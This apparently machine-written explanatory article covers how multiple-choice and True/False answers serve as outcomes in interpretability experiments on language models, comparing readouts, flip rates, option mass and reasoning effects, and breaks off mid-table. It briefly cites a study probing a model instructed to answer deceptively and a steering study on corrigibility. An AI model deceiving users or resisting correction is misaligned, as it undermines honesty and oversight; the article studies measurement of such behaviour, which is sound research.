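# Multiple-choice benchmarks as the behavioural outcome in tests of model representations

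## What is tested, and why fixed-choice questions are used

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, can often train a small classifier to recover some property of the text from the activations alone, such as whether a statement is true. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its answers change. Very often they use fixed-choice questions, which have a limited set of permitted answers, such as lettered options (multiple choice), True/False or YES/NO.

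Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran one such test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They told the model to answer deceptively, showed it 1,600 short factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and recorded whether it replied True or False. A probe (the small classifier just described) predicts whether each statement is true from the activations just before the reply. The team broke those activations into many small components, removed the ones the probe weights most, and showed the model the same statements again. If the model uses the information the probe relies on, many answers should switch. About 6 percent switched, compared with 1 percent when the team removed random components.

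### The parts of the experiment

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores $z$ into probabilities by $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. So a prompt that stops where the answer should begin yields an answer before the model has written anything. One only has to compare the logit of "True" with the logit of "False". Their difference is the margin,

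$$M = z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}},$$

and its sign gives the forced choice. A margin of 1.5 makes True about 4.5 times as probable as False, since $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. An intervention that pulls the margin down to 0.2 leaves the answer at True. One that pulls it to −0.2 turns the answer to False, and the experimenter counts a flip. The flip rate is the share of counted questions whose answer changes under the intervention.

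Between the input and the logits lie dozens of layers. At every token position the model carries a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}.$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every later layer reads from it, so a change at layer 20, where Tiwari and colleagues made theirs, can affect all the computation after that point.

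A linear probe is a vector of weights $w$, fitted on labelled examples, whose output for activations $h$ is $w^\top h$. The direction $w$ is an example of a feature, a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent some property. Features can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates the activations as a sum, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$. The directions $d_i$ come from a large learned dictionary (16,384 in the Gemma experiment), and only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are nonzero for any one text.

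Researchers then have three common ways to intervene. Ablation subtracts the contribution of a chosen set $S$ of features, so that the model continues from $\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$. Steering adds a direction, $h + \lambda r$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $r$ is usually the average difference between activations on texts that show some behaviour and texts that don't. Activation patching copies in activations from a run on a different input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs each question with a variant whose options are reordered or labelled with other symbols, so that the correct symbol differs. For example, the correct answer might be B in one version and D in the other. If an activation copied from the D version makes the model answer D to the B version, the answer depends on something in that activation.

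### Decodable information and used information

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and researchers found that classifiers could recover many properties from activations, including syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. It was much less clear what one could conclude from these results. An early worry was that the probe might have learned to compute a property itself, rather than detecting it in the model's representations.

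Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise labels. They trained probes to predict parts of speech (45 tags) from the activations of ELMo, a language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probes again on these tags. No representation of language encodes the random assignment, so a probe can succeed at it only by memorising which word got which tag. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but their selectivity, which is Hewitt and Liang's term for the gap between real and random accuracy, is 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear probe.

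*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag. This makes the control easy for a probe that only memorises, and not much like language. The replacement the paper proposed behaves almost identically, according to Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Researchers still use controls of this type. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states taken from a model's written reasoning. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat controls trained on shuffled labels. The average lead was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1.

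A selective probe, though, shows only that the information is in the activations, not that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to how probing works. The probe learns from frozen activations after the model's training has ended, and its training never uses the model's outputs. He also reports an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training data in which a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's activations.

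Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its activations and measuring the effect on its behaviour. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the probe's directions out of the activations, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The model was BERT, which predicts words from their context. The behavioural outcome was its accuracy at predicting the word from an open vocabulary, without a fixed set of answer options.

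| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
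| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The bottom two rows support the paper's argument. A probe easily finds phrase boundaries (always guessing the more common label would score about 59), but removing them doesn't hurt the model's performance. Part of speech is equally easy to find, and removing it hurts performance far more than removing random directions does. The huge drop in the dependency row is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because random removal does nearly the same damage. The 738 directions removed are almost all of the 768-dimensional space. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.87), but with only six properties, the test would be unlikely to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

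The conclusion about phrase boundaries also depends on the behaviour measured. The table's figures come from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, and in those runs removing the end-of-phrase information improved accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing that information lowered accuracy slightly, by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Belinkov describes a similar pattern in work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradients to adjust a model's activations for subject-verb agreement. Performance barely changed on ordinary text but improved on sentences written to test agreement, and they concluded that the probe had found something the model uses.

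A model uses a piece of information if its output would be different without that information, so any test of use needs an output to compare. It also has to be an output that the information could affect. Word prediction is enough for grammar, but for truthfulness or willingness to accept correction, researchers have to ask the model questions.

### Why the answers are fixed

Researchers could let the model reply freely, but then someone has to judge what each reply shows. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give this as the reason steering researchers adopted multiple-choice prompts. Whether a text shows some quality is subjective and hard to quantify, whereas a choice between an option that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't can be compared directly before and after the intervention. The alternatives they review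 have narrow uses. One team that steered a model towards talk of weddings counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", which works for a topic but has no obvious equivalent for an abstract trait.

A drawback of fixed-choice questions is that the format itself may produce the effect. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, that is, to accept changes to itself, and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt included options (A) and (B), the model authorised the change. Without them, it replied that it could not alter its tone without proper authorisation. This is a single printed example, but it shows that a model's fixed-choice answer can differ from its open-ended one.

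A fixed-choice question also comes with an answer key, so nobody needs to grade the responses, provided the key is right and the question has one best answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large evaluation suite known as HELM, includes a sample question on whether tap water is safe to drink. The keyed answer is that it depends on where you are, but someone in a city with good water could reasonably pick the plain yes. For traits such as corrigibility, there is no correct answer, and the key only records which option shows the behaviour.

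The expected score from guessing is also known: 50 percent for True/False questions, 25 percent for four options and 20 percent for five. On 500 four-option questions, a model that guesses will score between about 21 and 29 percent 95 percent of the time, so researchers can tell when an intervention has reduced a model to guessing. These figures apply only if the model picks one of the options. When Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 Small freely generate answers to four-option questions, from a set of 260, about the colour of an object, it got 6 percent right, presumably because most of its outputs weren't option letters.

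Because the questions stay the same before and after the change, each is compared with itself, and differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The result covers only those questions in that wording. Scoring an answer also takes just one token. The experimenter knows where that token will appear, can intervene there, and needs only one pass through the model, with no random sampling. However, this method ignores whatever the model would have written next. The same letter can have several near-identical tokens, so *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), an early attempt to trace multiple-choice answering inside DeepMind's Chinchilla model, ended its prompt in a way that kept the probability from spreading across them.

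The margin has a further use because it is a smooth function of the activations, which a count of flipped answers is not. Tiwari and colleagues could therefore compute for each SAE feature how strongly the margin responds to a small change in it, averaged over the data:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial f_i} \right|.$$

One backward pass per statement estimates the effect of ablating each of the 16,384 features, whereas ablating them one at a time on 1,600 statements would take about 26 million forward passes. The resulting ranking is a guess that still has to be tested by ablation, because a gradient describes an infinitesimal change and an ablation removes the whole feature.

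Free-text answers usually need a judge to score them, nowadays a second language model, and that judge can be biased. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), which proposes a steering method called SKOP, relies on such a judge for its main steering results but adds a test without one. The test uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with its best correct and best incorrect answers, labelled A and B in random order, and the letter with the higher logit counts as the reply. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SKOP raised accuracy from 72.0 to 84.2 percent, the second-highest result among the eight steering methods compared. It ranked sixth of the same eight when the judge scored free-text answers on TruthfulQA. The difference can't be put down to the judge alone, because the judge's scale also rewards informative answers and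 the team built the steering vectors for the two-option test from lettered examples. Fixed-choice questions remove the judge as a source of error, but they also change what is being measured.

### Question sets that already existed

Interpretability researchers inherited the multiple-choice format. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace it to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which he proposed as an efficient measure of pupils' reading. The US Army used the format at scale in 1917, and machine scoring later helped it spread to schools and college admissions. Language researchers first borrowed questions from human exams and had models score each option separately. In 2023 Robinson and Wingate showed that researchers could instead give a model the question with all its options and have it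 pick one, which was easy to score and resembled a human test. AI companies adopted this method to present their models, which encouraged people to write more multiple-choice question sets. By Balepur and colleagues' count, multiple-choice tasks make up 32 percent of HELM and 71 percent of the evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. They estimate, however, that about 7 percent of what users ask ChatGPT involves judging or comparing given answers.

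Three of these sets recur in experiments on activations.

- MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), covers 57 subjects, at levels from elementary to professional. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, many of them practice exams. It has roughly 16,000 questions with four options each, and *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that many strong models of that time did poorly on it. The Chinchilla study used only six subjects, ones on which the model did particularly well.
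- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of grade-school science questions, in Mueller and colleagues' version about 5,000 Easy and 2,500 Challenge items with four options. They describe their own work as the first causal investigation of how models answer it.
- TruthfulQA, from *TruthfulQA* (2021), spreads its 817 questions over 38 categories. Its authors were after what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model is likely to produce because they are common in its training text. They wrote 437 of the questions with the help of trials on a target model and 380 without. The set has a free-answer version and a multiple-choice version, so a TruthfulQA score means little until one knows which of them produced it.

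Ready-made question sets save work and let different teams compare results. They are also public, so models may have been trained on the questions and answers.

### Measuring the behaviour and checking for damage

An experiment may use fixed-choice questions to measure the behaviour under study, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their True/False statements, where changed answers were the finding. An experiment may also use them to check that the intervention hasn't simply broken the model, which changed answers would suggest. The check matters because almost any large disturbance changes answers, as the random removals in BERT did.

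In Luo and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two methods raised scores on TruthfulQA but lowered accuracy on ARC's Challenge questions, a loss that TruthfulQA alone would not have shown. Contrastive activation addition, a standard method that adds a steering vector to the residual stream, raised the judge's score on TruthfulQA from 46.1 to 76.8. ARC accuracy, averaged over the paper's four steering tasks, fell from 66.3 to 25.0 percent, which is what guessing would give. The other method reached 81.6 on TruthfulQA and 15.8 percent on ARC. A score that far below chance suggests that many of the outputs were no longer valid options.

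The same question set can serve different roles. Luo and colleagues use ARC as a damage check, while for Mueller and colleagues it is the object of study. Some damage checks are less demanding than ARC. Tiwari and colleagues count the share of outputs that remain a valid True or False, which stayed at 100 percent throughout, but a model that answered False to everything would also pass. They add that the model's next-token probabilities shifted only a little, which is better evidence. Accuracy on a general benchmark can also miss changes. If an intervention turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the score stays the same even though 100 answers have changed.

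## How a model's output becomes a counted answer

To count flips, researchers need one answer per question before the intervention and one after it. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary and, if allowed to continue, some text. The readout is the rule that turns this output into a single answer. Two teams that make the same change to the same model can report different flip rates just because their readouts differ.

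### The common readouts

For lettered questions, the cheapest readout lists the options, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and takes the letter with the highest logit:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} z_c.$$

Converting logits to probabilities doesn't change their order, so this is also the most probable letter. The experimenter does have to decide which of a letter's near-identical tokens to count, such as "A" with or without a space in front. The same problem arises with words. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for judging statements about images, pools five spellings of "True", with and without capitals and a leading space:

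$$\ell(\mathcal{T}) = \log \sum_{s \in \mathcal{T}} P(s).$$

It does the same for "False", and the margin is then $\ell(\mathcal{T}) - \ell(\mathcal{F})$.

With more than two options, a margin needs a rival to compare against. One choice is the logit of the keyed answer minus that of its strongest competitor,

$$M = z_{\text{key}} - \max_{c \neq \text{key}} z_c,$$

which is positive exactly when the forced choice is correct. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, uses the gap between the two highest-scoring options, whichever they are. That gap measures confidence and is never negative, so it can be the same before and after an intervention that has swapped the top two options.

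Researchers who want a confidence between 0 and 1 often renormalise, dividing each permitted answer's probability by the total for the permitted set $\mathcal{O}$:

$$q_c = \frac{p_c}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{O}} p_k} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{O}} e^{z_k}}.$$

With two permitted answers this equals $1/(1+e^{-M})$, the margin on a different scale. Renormalising never changes which answer wins.

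A readout can also ignore the letters and score the text of each option. Eliasof takes the mean log-probability of the option's tokens, each given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$s_m = \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{t=1}^{n_m} \log p(y_{m,t} \mid x, y_{m,<t}).$$

Each extra token lowers the sum, so without dividing by the number of tokens $n_m$, long options would tend to lose simply for being long. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also uses the plain sum, and a third version that corrects for how probable the option is without the question. In that paper, the model is given the question followed by one option at a time, a format known as cloze scoring. The order of the options can't affect the scores, but a question such as "Which of these is the largest?" doesn't make sense without the other options.

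The last readout is an answer extracted from text the model generates. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, search the reply for patterns such as "The answer is: C" and record no answer if nothing matches. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives three reasons for preferring probabilities: a pattern can miss a correct reply with unexpected wording, the text can depend on the sampling method, and the order and phrasing of the options can influence a generated answer too much. Some companies don't release the necessary probabilities for their models, as *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5. That matters little for experiments on activations, which need open weights anyway.

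### One question, two answers

Suppose a model reads the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen, B. Carbon dioxide, C. Nitrogen, D. Hydrogen". Its next-token probabilities are 0.88 for "The", 0.040 for A, 0.030 for B, 0.006 for C and 0.004 for D, with the rest spread over other tokens. If it continues generating, it writes "The answer is B." If the experimenter instead scores the text of each option, "Oxygen" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "Carbon dioxide" is two tokens with log-probabilities of −2.5 and −0.1. The other two gases score lower.

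| Readout | Calculation | Counted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest letter | A 0.040, B 0.030 | A |
| Margin of B over A | ln(0.030/0.040) = −0.29 | A |
| Renormalised over the letters | A 0.50, B 0.375 | A |
| Option text, summed | Oxygen −2.0, carbon dioxide −2.6 | A |
| Option text, averaged | Oxygen −2.0, carbon dioxide −1.3 | B |
| Written answer | "The answer is B." | B |

Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of A to 0.034 and raises that of B to 0.036. The first three readouts then change from a wrong answer to a right one, even if the model writes the same text as before. Conversely, an intervention might make the model write "The answer is A" without changing the letter probabilities at the first position, and a letter readout would record no effect.

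Together, the four letters here have only 8 percent of the probability. This total is called the option mass. When it is low, the model will probably begin its reply with something other than an option letter.

### First-token answers and written answers

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested four chat models on MMLU and compared the letter each model gave the highest probability with its written answer. The prompt asked for a single letter. They trained a classifier to find the chosen option in each written reply.

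| Model | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Questions where the two differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2% |

Gemma's first-token accuracy is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, although its written answers are right half the time. Part of the reason is that Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the letter came a token or two later. The Llama 2 models usually began with a space, which also delayed the letter. Reading the letter at its later position made the results slightly more robust to rewording, but the written answers were still more robust. Mistral's two accuracies are almost equal, yet the two readouts give different answers to one question in ten. Because a flip rate compares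 individual answers, matching accuracies do not show that two readouts are interchangeable.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), much of the same group, gave six chat models 414 survey questions asking for opinions on public issues, which models often decline to answer. Each question was given with its options in ten different orders. For Llama 2, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 66.2 percent of questions at 7 billion parameters and 13.3 percent at 70 billion. Refusals explained a good part of this but not all. When the prompt contained a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", the 70-billion model's most probable letter was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so the example had mostly affected the first token. Refusals also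 occurred on MMLU, where Llama2-7b-Chat declined every question on moral scenarios, although a letter readout still records an answer to each.

These models are now old, and later ones follow instructions better. Molfese and colleagues tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and had people read 1,000 of their replies to MMLU questions. They measured agreement with the human readers using Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Answers taken from letter probabilities scored 94.1 when the prompt prescribed an answer format and 74.7 when it didn't. Answers extracted by pattern matching scored 97.9 and 90.7 under the same two conditions, and fell to 84.3 when the models reasoned in writing first.

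xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, did better than pattern matching overall, but it rarely rejects replies that contradict themselves. Molfese and colleagues changed the final answer in 1,000 replies so that it contradicted the reasoning, and the larger version of xFinder marked only 1.9 percent of them as having no valid answer. This matters after an intervention because steering can make a model's text incoherent, and an extractor like this would still assign a letter to it.

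The discrepancies are larger in some recent models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6 percent by letter probabilities and 45.7 percent by generated answers on RedSage-Bench, a multiple-choice cybersecurity benchmark. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 percent by letter probabilities and 85.9 percent by generated answers. Letter probabilities can therefore give a higher or lower score than generated answers, although the 2024 results might suggest that they always give a lower one. Here, the choice of readout determines which model scores higher. The generated-answer scores come from one configuration, and the same paper reports elsewhere that changing the prompt style or the parsing can change such scores a lot.

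### When the model answers a different question

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a prompt where the letter readout, unlike in the cases so far, didn't concern the question the model was answering. One model writes a short note about a passage. A reader model, which sees only the note, answers a four-option question about the passage. A third model gets the note and the question and forecasts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In the main test, the same model played all three parts, and the paper compared its forecast with whether it had answered correctly as the reader.

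The prompt quotes the question in full, including its closing instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The request for a forecast comes after that. The readout takes the log-probability $\ell_o$ of each permitted number at the start of the reply and calculates a weighted mean:

$$p_S = \frac{\sum_{o} (o/100)\, e^{\ell_o}}{\sum_{o} e^{\ell_o}}.$$

This readout always gives a plausible forecast between 0.1 and 0.9, but the models usually began by answering the quoted question. On 120 constructed prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter in 118 cases and never the start of a permitted number. In one example, the model wrote "A" and then gave its forecast, "50", one line after the position that the readout scored.

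Guo and colleagues measure the fault with the option mass,

$$\mu = \sum_{t \in T} p(t),$$

where $T$ is the set of distinct first tokens of the permitted answers, as they are tokenised after the actual prompt. On the 120 prompts the median was $1.42 \times 10^{-15}$. Computing it needs no answer key. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning, because on at least half of the questions most of the probability then lies outside the permitted answers.

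Half of the notes stated the correct letter, which the model could have copied. The other 60 were about an unrelated passage, and the model still put a letter first on 58 of them, so copying can't be the only cause. To find the cause, the team took 64 questions with one fixed note and deleted the quoted instruction to answer with a letter. Before the deletion, a letter was the most probable token on 95 to 98 percent of questions for the three Qwen3 models (4B, 8B and 14B). Afterwards, the figure was zero for all three. Deleting the list of options but keeping the instruction left it at 67 to 89 percent. So the instruction triggers the letter in these models. Phi-3 stopped giving letters only when both the instruction and the options were deleted.

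Renormalising hides how much total probability the model gives the allowed answers, because it depends only on the ratios between them. If the five numbers have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the forecast is 0.5. Dividing all five probabilities by $10^{15}$ leaves the forecast at 0.5. The letter A may have a probability of almost 1, but its logit is not in the formula. Likewise, the margin between True and False can be 1.5 whether the two words together have nearly all the probability or a billionth of it.

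The team fixed this by supplying the beginning of the reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and scoring the next token. On Qwen3-4B, the median option mass rose from $2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ to 0.999. The team then used 240 passages to check whether the forecasts had improved. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a case where the reader was right gets a higher forecast than a case where it was wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC over the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.4929 to 0.6152, with a 95 percent interval for the gain of 0.045 to 0.199, though the interval for Qwen3-14B alone includes zero. Putting markers around the quoted question and asking the model not to answer it worked much less well. On Qwen3-4B, this left 43 of 64 questions below the threshold, compared with 2 when the team supplied the beginning of the reply.

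Across four models, forecasts read from the text the model wrote unaided had an AUC 0.077 lower than forecasts read using the supplied opening. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts could hardly rank them. Probabilities can show differences between questions that written answers don't, which is a reason not to abandon the probabilities whenever the two disagree.

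### What option mass can and can't tell

A high option mass means that the model is likely to start its reply with a permitted answer, but not that the score measures what the experimenter wants. After the repair, the forecasts still had a mean squared error of 0.2544 on the Qwen3 average, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Deleting the quoted instruction instead of supplying an opening also brought the Qwen3 models' median option mass above 0.9998, but it gave a lower AUC than the supplied opening over all four models tested.

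Option mass can be high even when the score can't distinguish the options. G-Eval, a method in which a language model rates summaries from 1 to 5, ends its prompt without a space. When Guo and colleagues put a space before each number, the option mass on Qwen3-4B rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But the tokeniser makes the space a separate token, so all five options began with the same token and received the same score.

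A low mass may be harmless. When Qwen3-4B answered 240 lettered questions as the reader, scoring the letters with a leading space gave median masses below $10^{-11}$, and scoring them without the space gave almost 1, but the two versions picked the same option 96 percent of the time. The handling of the space can matter more elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenising the space before the letter, and Guo and colleagues cite it for accuracy changes of up to 11 percent and changes in the ranking of models.

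Renormalising over the answer options sometimes makes a score useful even when those options have very little probability. The software library lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence by showing it its own answer, asking whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reading the probability of the word "True". On 500 MMLU questions, the three Qwen3 models mostly began by answering the quoted question again, and "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$. The raw probability of "True" ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.503. Renormalising over the two words raised the average to 0.660. On 500 short-answer questions from TriviaQA, it raised the average from 0.473 to 0.860.

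The reason is that the raw score mixes two quantities:

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log \mu + \log \frac{P(\text{True})}{\mu},$$

with $\mu$ here the combined probability of the two words. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B tended to put more probability on a letter when its answer was right, which left less for "True" and "False". The first term therefore pulled right answers down, and renormalising removes it. In the forecasting task, removing the same term left a score that was no better than chance. Option mass was tiny in both cases, and only a comparison with the correct outcomes could tell them apart.

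The formula separates two ways an intervention on activations can lower the probability of an answer. The intervention can move the model towards the other answer, or make it less likely to give any permitted answer. The margin measures only the first effect. An experimenter can tell which happened by reporting both the margin and the option mass before and after the intervention.

Ordinary multiple-choice tests don't have the problem with quoted instructions. Guo and colleagues checked 8,412 fixed-choice tasks in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing library, and none quotes a question with its own answer instruction before asking something else. The problem can arise in experiments that show a model a question and ask about it, for example how confident the model is or whether someone else's answer is right. Taking the answer from generated text doesn't prevent it. OpenCompass, another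 testing library, has 27 grading set-ups that give a judge model a lettered question and take the first A or B in its reply to mean "correct" or "incorrect". With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, Guo and colleagues compared 500 gradings with the options in two orders. The judge gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the right option's letter was also the letter of the wrong verdict, and once when it wasn't. The software accepted every verdict in the original order as valid.

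Supplying the start of the reply doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which asks models to pick a number freely, found that the probability of a valid whole number was below 0.0001 for Mistral-7B-Instruct in the condition where the researchers supplied the opening. The option mass therefore has to be measured again after every such fix.

### Models that reason before they answer

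Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token of the reply reveals little about the answer. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma4-31B-it put a probability of 0.995 on a single opening token for school mathematics problems, but forcing it to open with other likely tokens barely changed how often it solved them. In Guo and colleagues' test of lm-polygraph, the library allowed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to reason but cut off their replies after a few tokens. On all 500 MMLU questions, the library received only the marker that opens the reasoning, so it counted no answer as correct.

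Switching off a model's thinking mode only partly prevents it from reasoning before it answers. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with their thinking modes off or at the lowest available setting. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, 45.57 percent of replies still contained a visible step of reasoning before the answer. A strict instruction to answer directly reduced this to 5.39 percent. On yes/no questions the figures were 5.15 percent without the instruction and 0.12 percent with it, so True/False and YES/NO experiments are less affected.

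Researchers can also force an immediate answer by supplying "The answer is" and an open answer box. The same kind of repair helped in the forecasting task, but here it lowered the average multiple-choice accuracy of the four open models tested from 77.68 to 59.93 percent. About 5 points of that loss already appeared when the models were only told to answer directly. Some of the rest comes from the scoring, which counts the first boxed answer even if the model corrects itself afterwards. Still, a readout that forces an immediate letter measures how a model answers without working the problem out, and on difficult questions this can differ considerably from how it normally answers.

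If the model does reason first, the answer depends on the text $r$ that it happens to write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose an experimenter changes the prompt from $x$ to $x'$ by adding a hint that favours one option. The hint can affect the answer directly, with the reasoning held fixed, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning:

$$\text{direct} = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,\bigl[P(a \mid x', r) - P(a \mid x, r)\bigr],$$

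$$\text{indirect} = \sum_r \bigl[P(r \mid x') - P(r \mid x)\bigr]\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Researchers estimate the direct effect by keeping the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, adding the hint to the prompt and reading the answer. They estimate the indirect effect by pasting reasoning written with the hint after a prompt without it and reading the answer. The two effects need not add up to the total effect, because the hint may also change how much the model relies on its reasoning.

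*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates both effects for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B on yes/no questions from StrategyQA and four-option questions from OpenbookQA. With one kind of hint, the indirect effect was clearly nonzero in three of the four combinations of model and question set, and in several cases it was larger than the direct effect. With a hint placed in metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, and for Qwen the indirect effect was negative, so the written reasoning counteracted the hint.

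The same distinction applies to changes in activations. If the experimenter steers the model only at the answer position, after fixed reasoning, the effect on the answer is direct. If the steering is on while the model writes, it also changes the text that the answer depends on. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablated features that mattered both to a model's reasoning and to its prediction, and found similar effects on the answer's probability with and without written reasoning. Similar effects don't show that the ablation worked the same way in both cases, because it may have changed the answer by altering the written reasoning when there was any.

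How often a change in the written reasoning changes the answer depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly with written reasoning, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Over 21,238 continuations, the model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics with free numerical answers), 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the sets, but with numerical errors alone the rate still rose to 64.5 percent on BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic. On easy questions, then, a model may recover from an intervention that changed its written reasoning, which keeps the flip rate low. On hard questions, a small change early in the text can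 flip the answer without acting on the step at which the model chooses a letter.

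## Which questions are counted and how an effect is calculated

A readout gives each question one answer before the intervention and one after it, and the experimenter has to turn these pairs into a measure of the effect. The same intervention can look minor or serious depending on the measure, so it helps to calculate all the usual ones on one example.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 700 right. The experimenter ablates a feature and asks the same questions again. Of the 700 right answers, 60 become wrong. Of the 300 wrong answers, 40 become right and 20 change to a different wrong option.

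| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net accuracy change | (40 − 60) / 1,000 | −2 points | Did the model get better or worse at these questions? |
| Flip rate | (60 + 40 + 20) / 1,000 | 12% | How often did the answer change? |
| Flip rate, initially right | 60 / 700 | 8.6% | How often did the model lose a right answer? |
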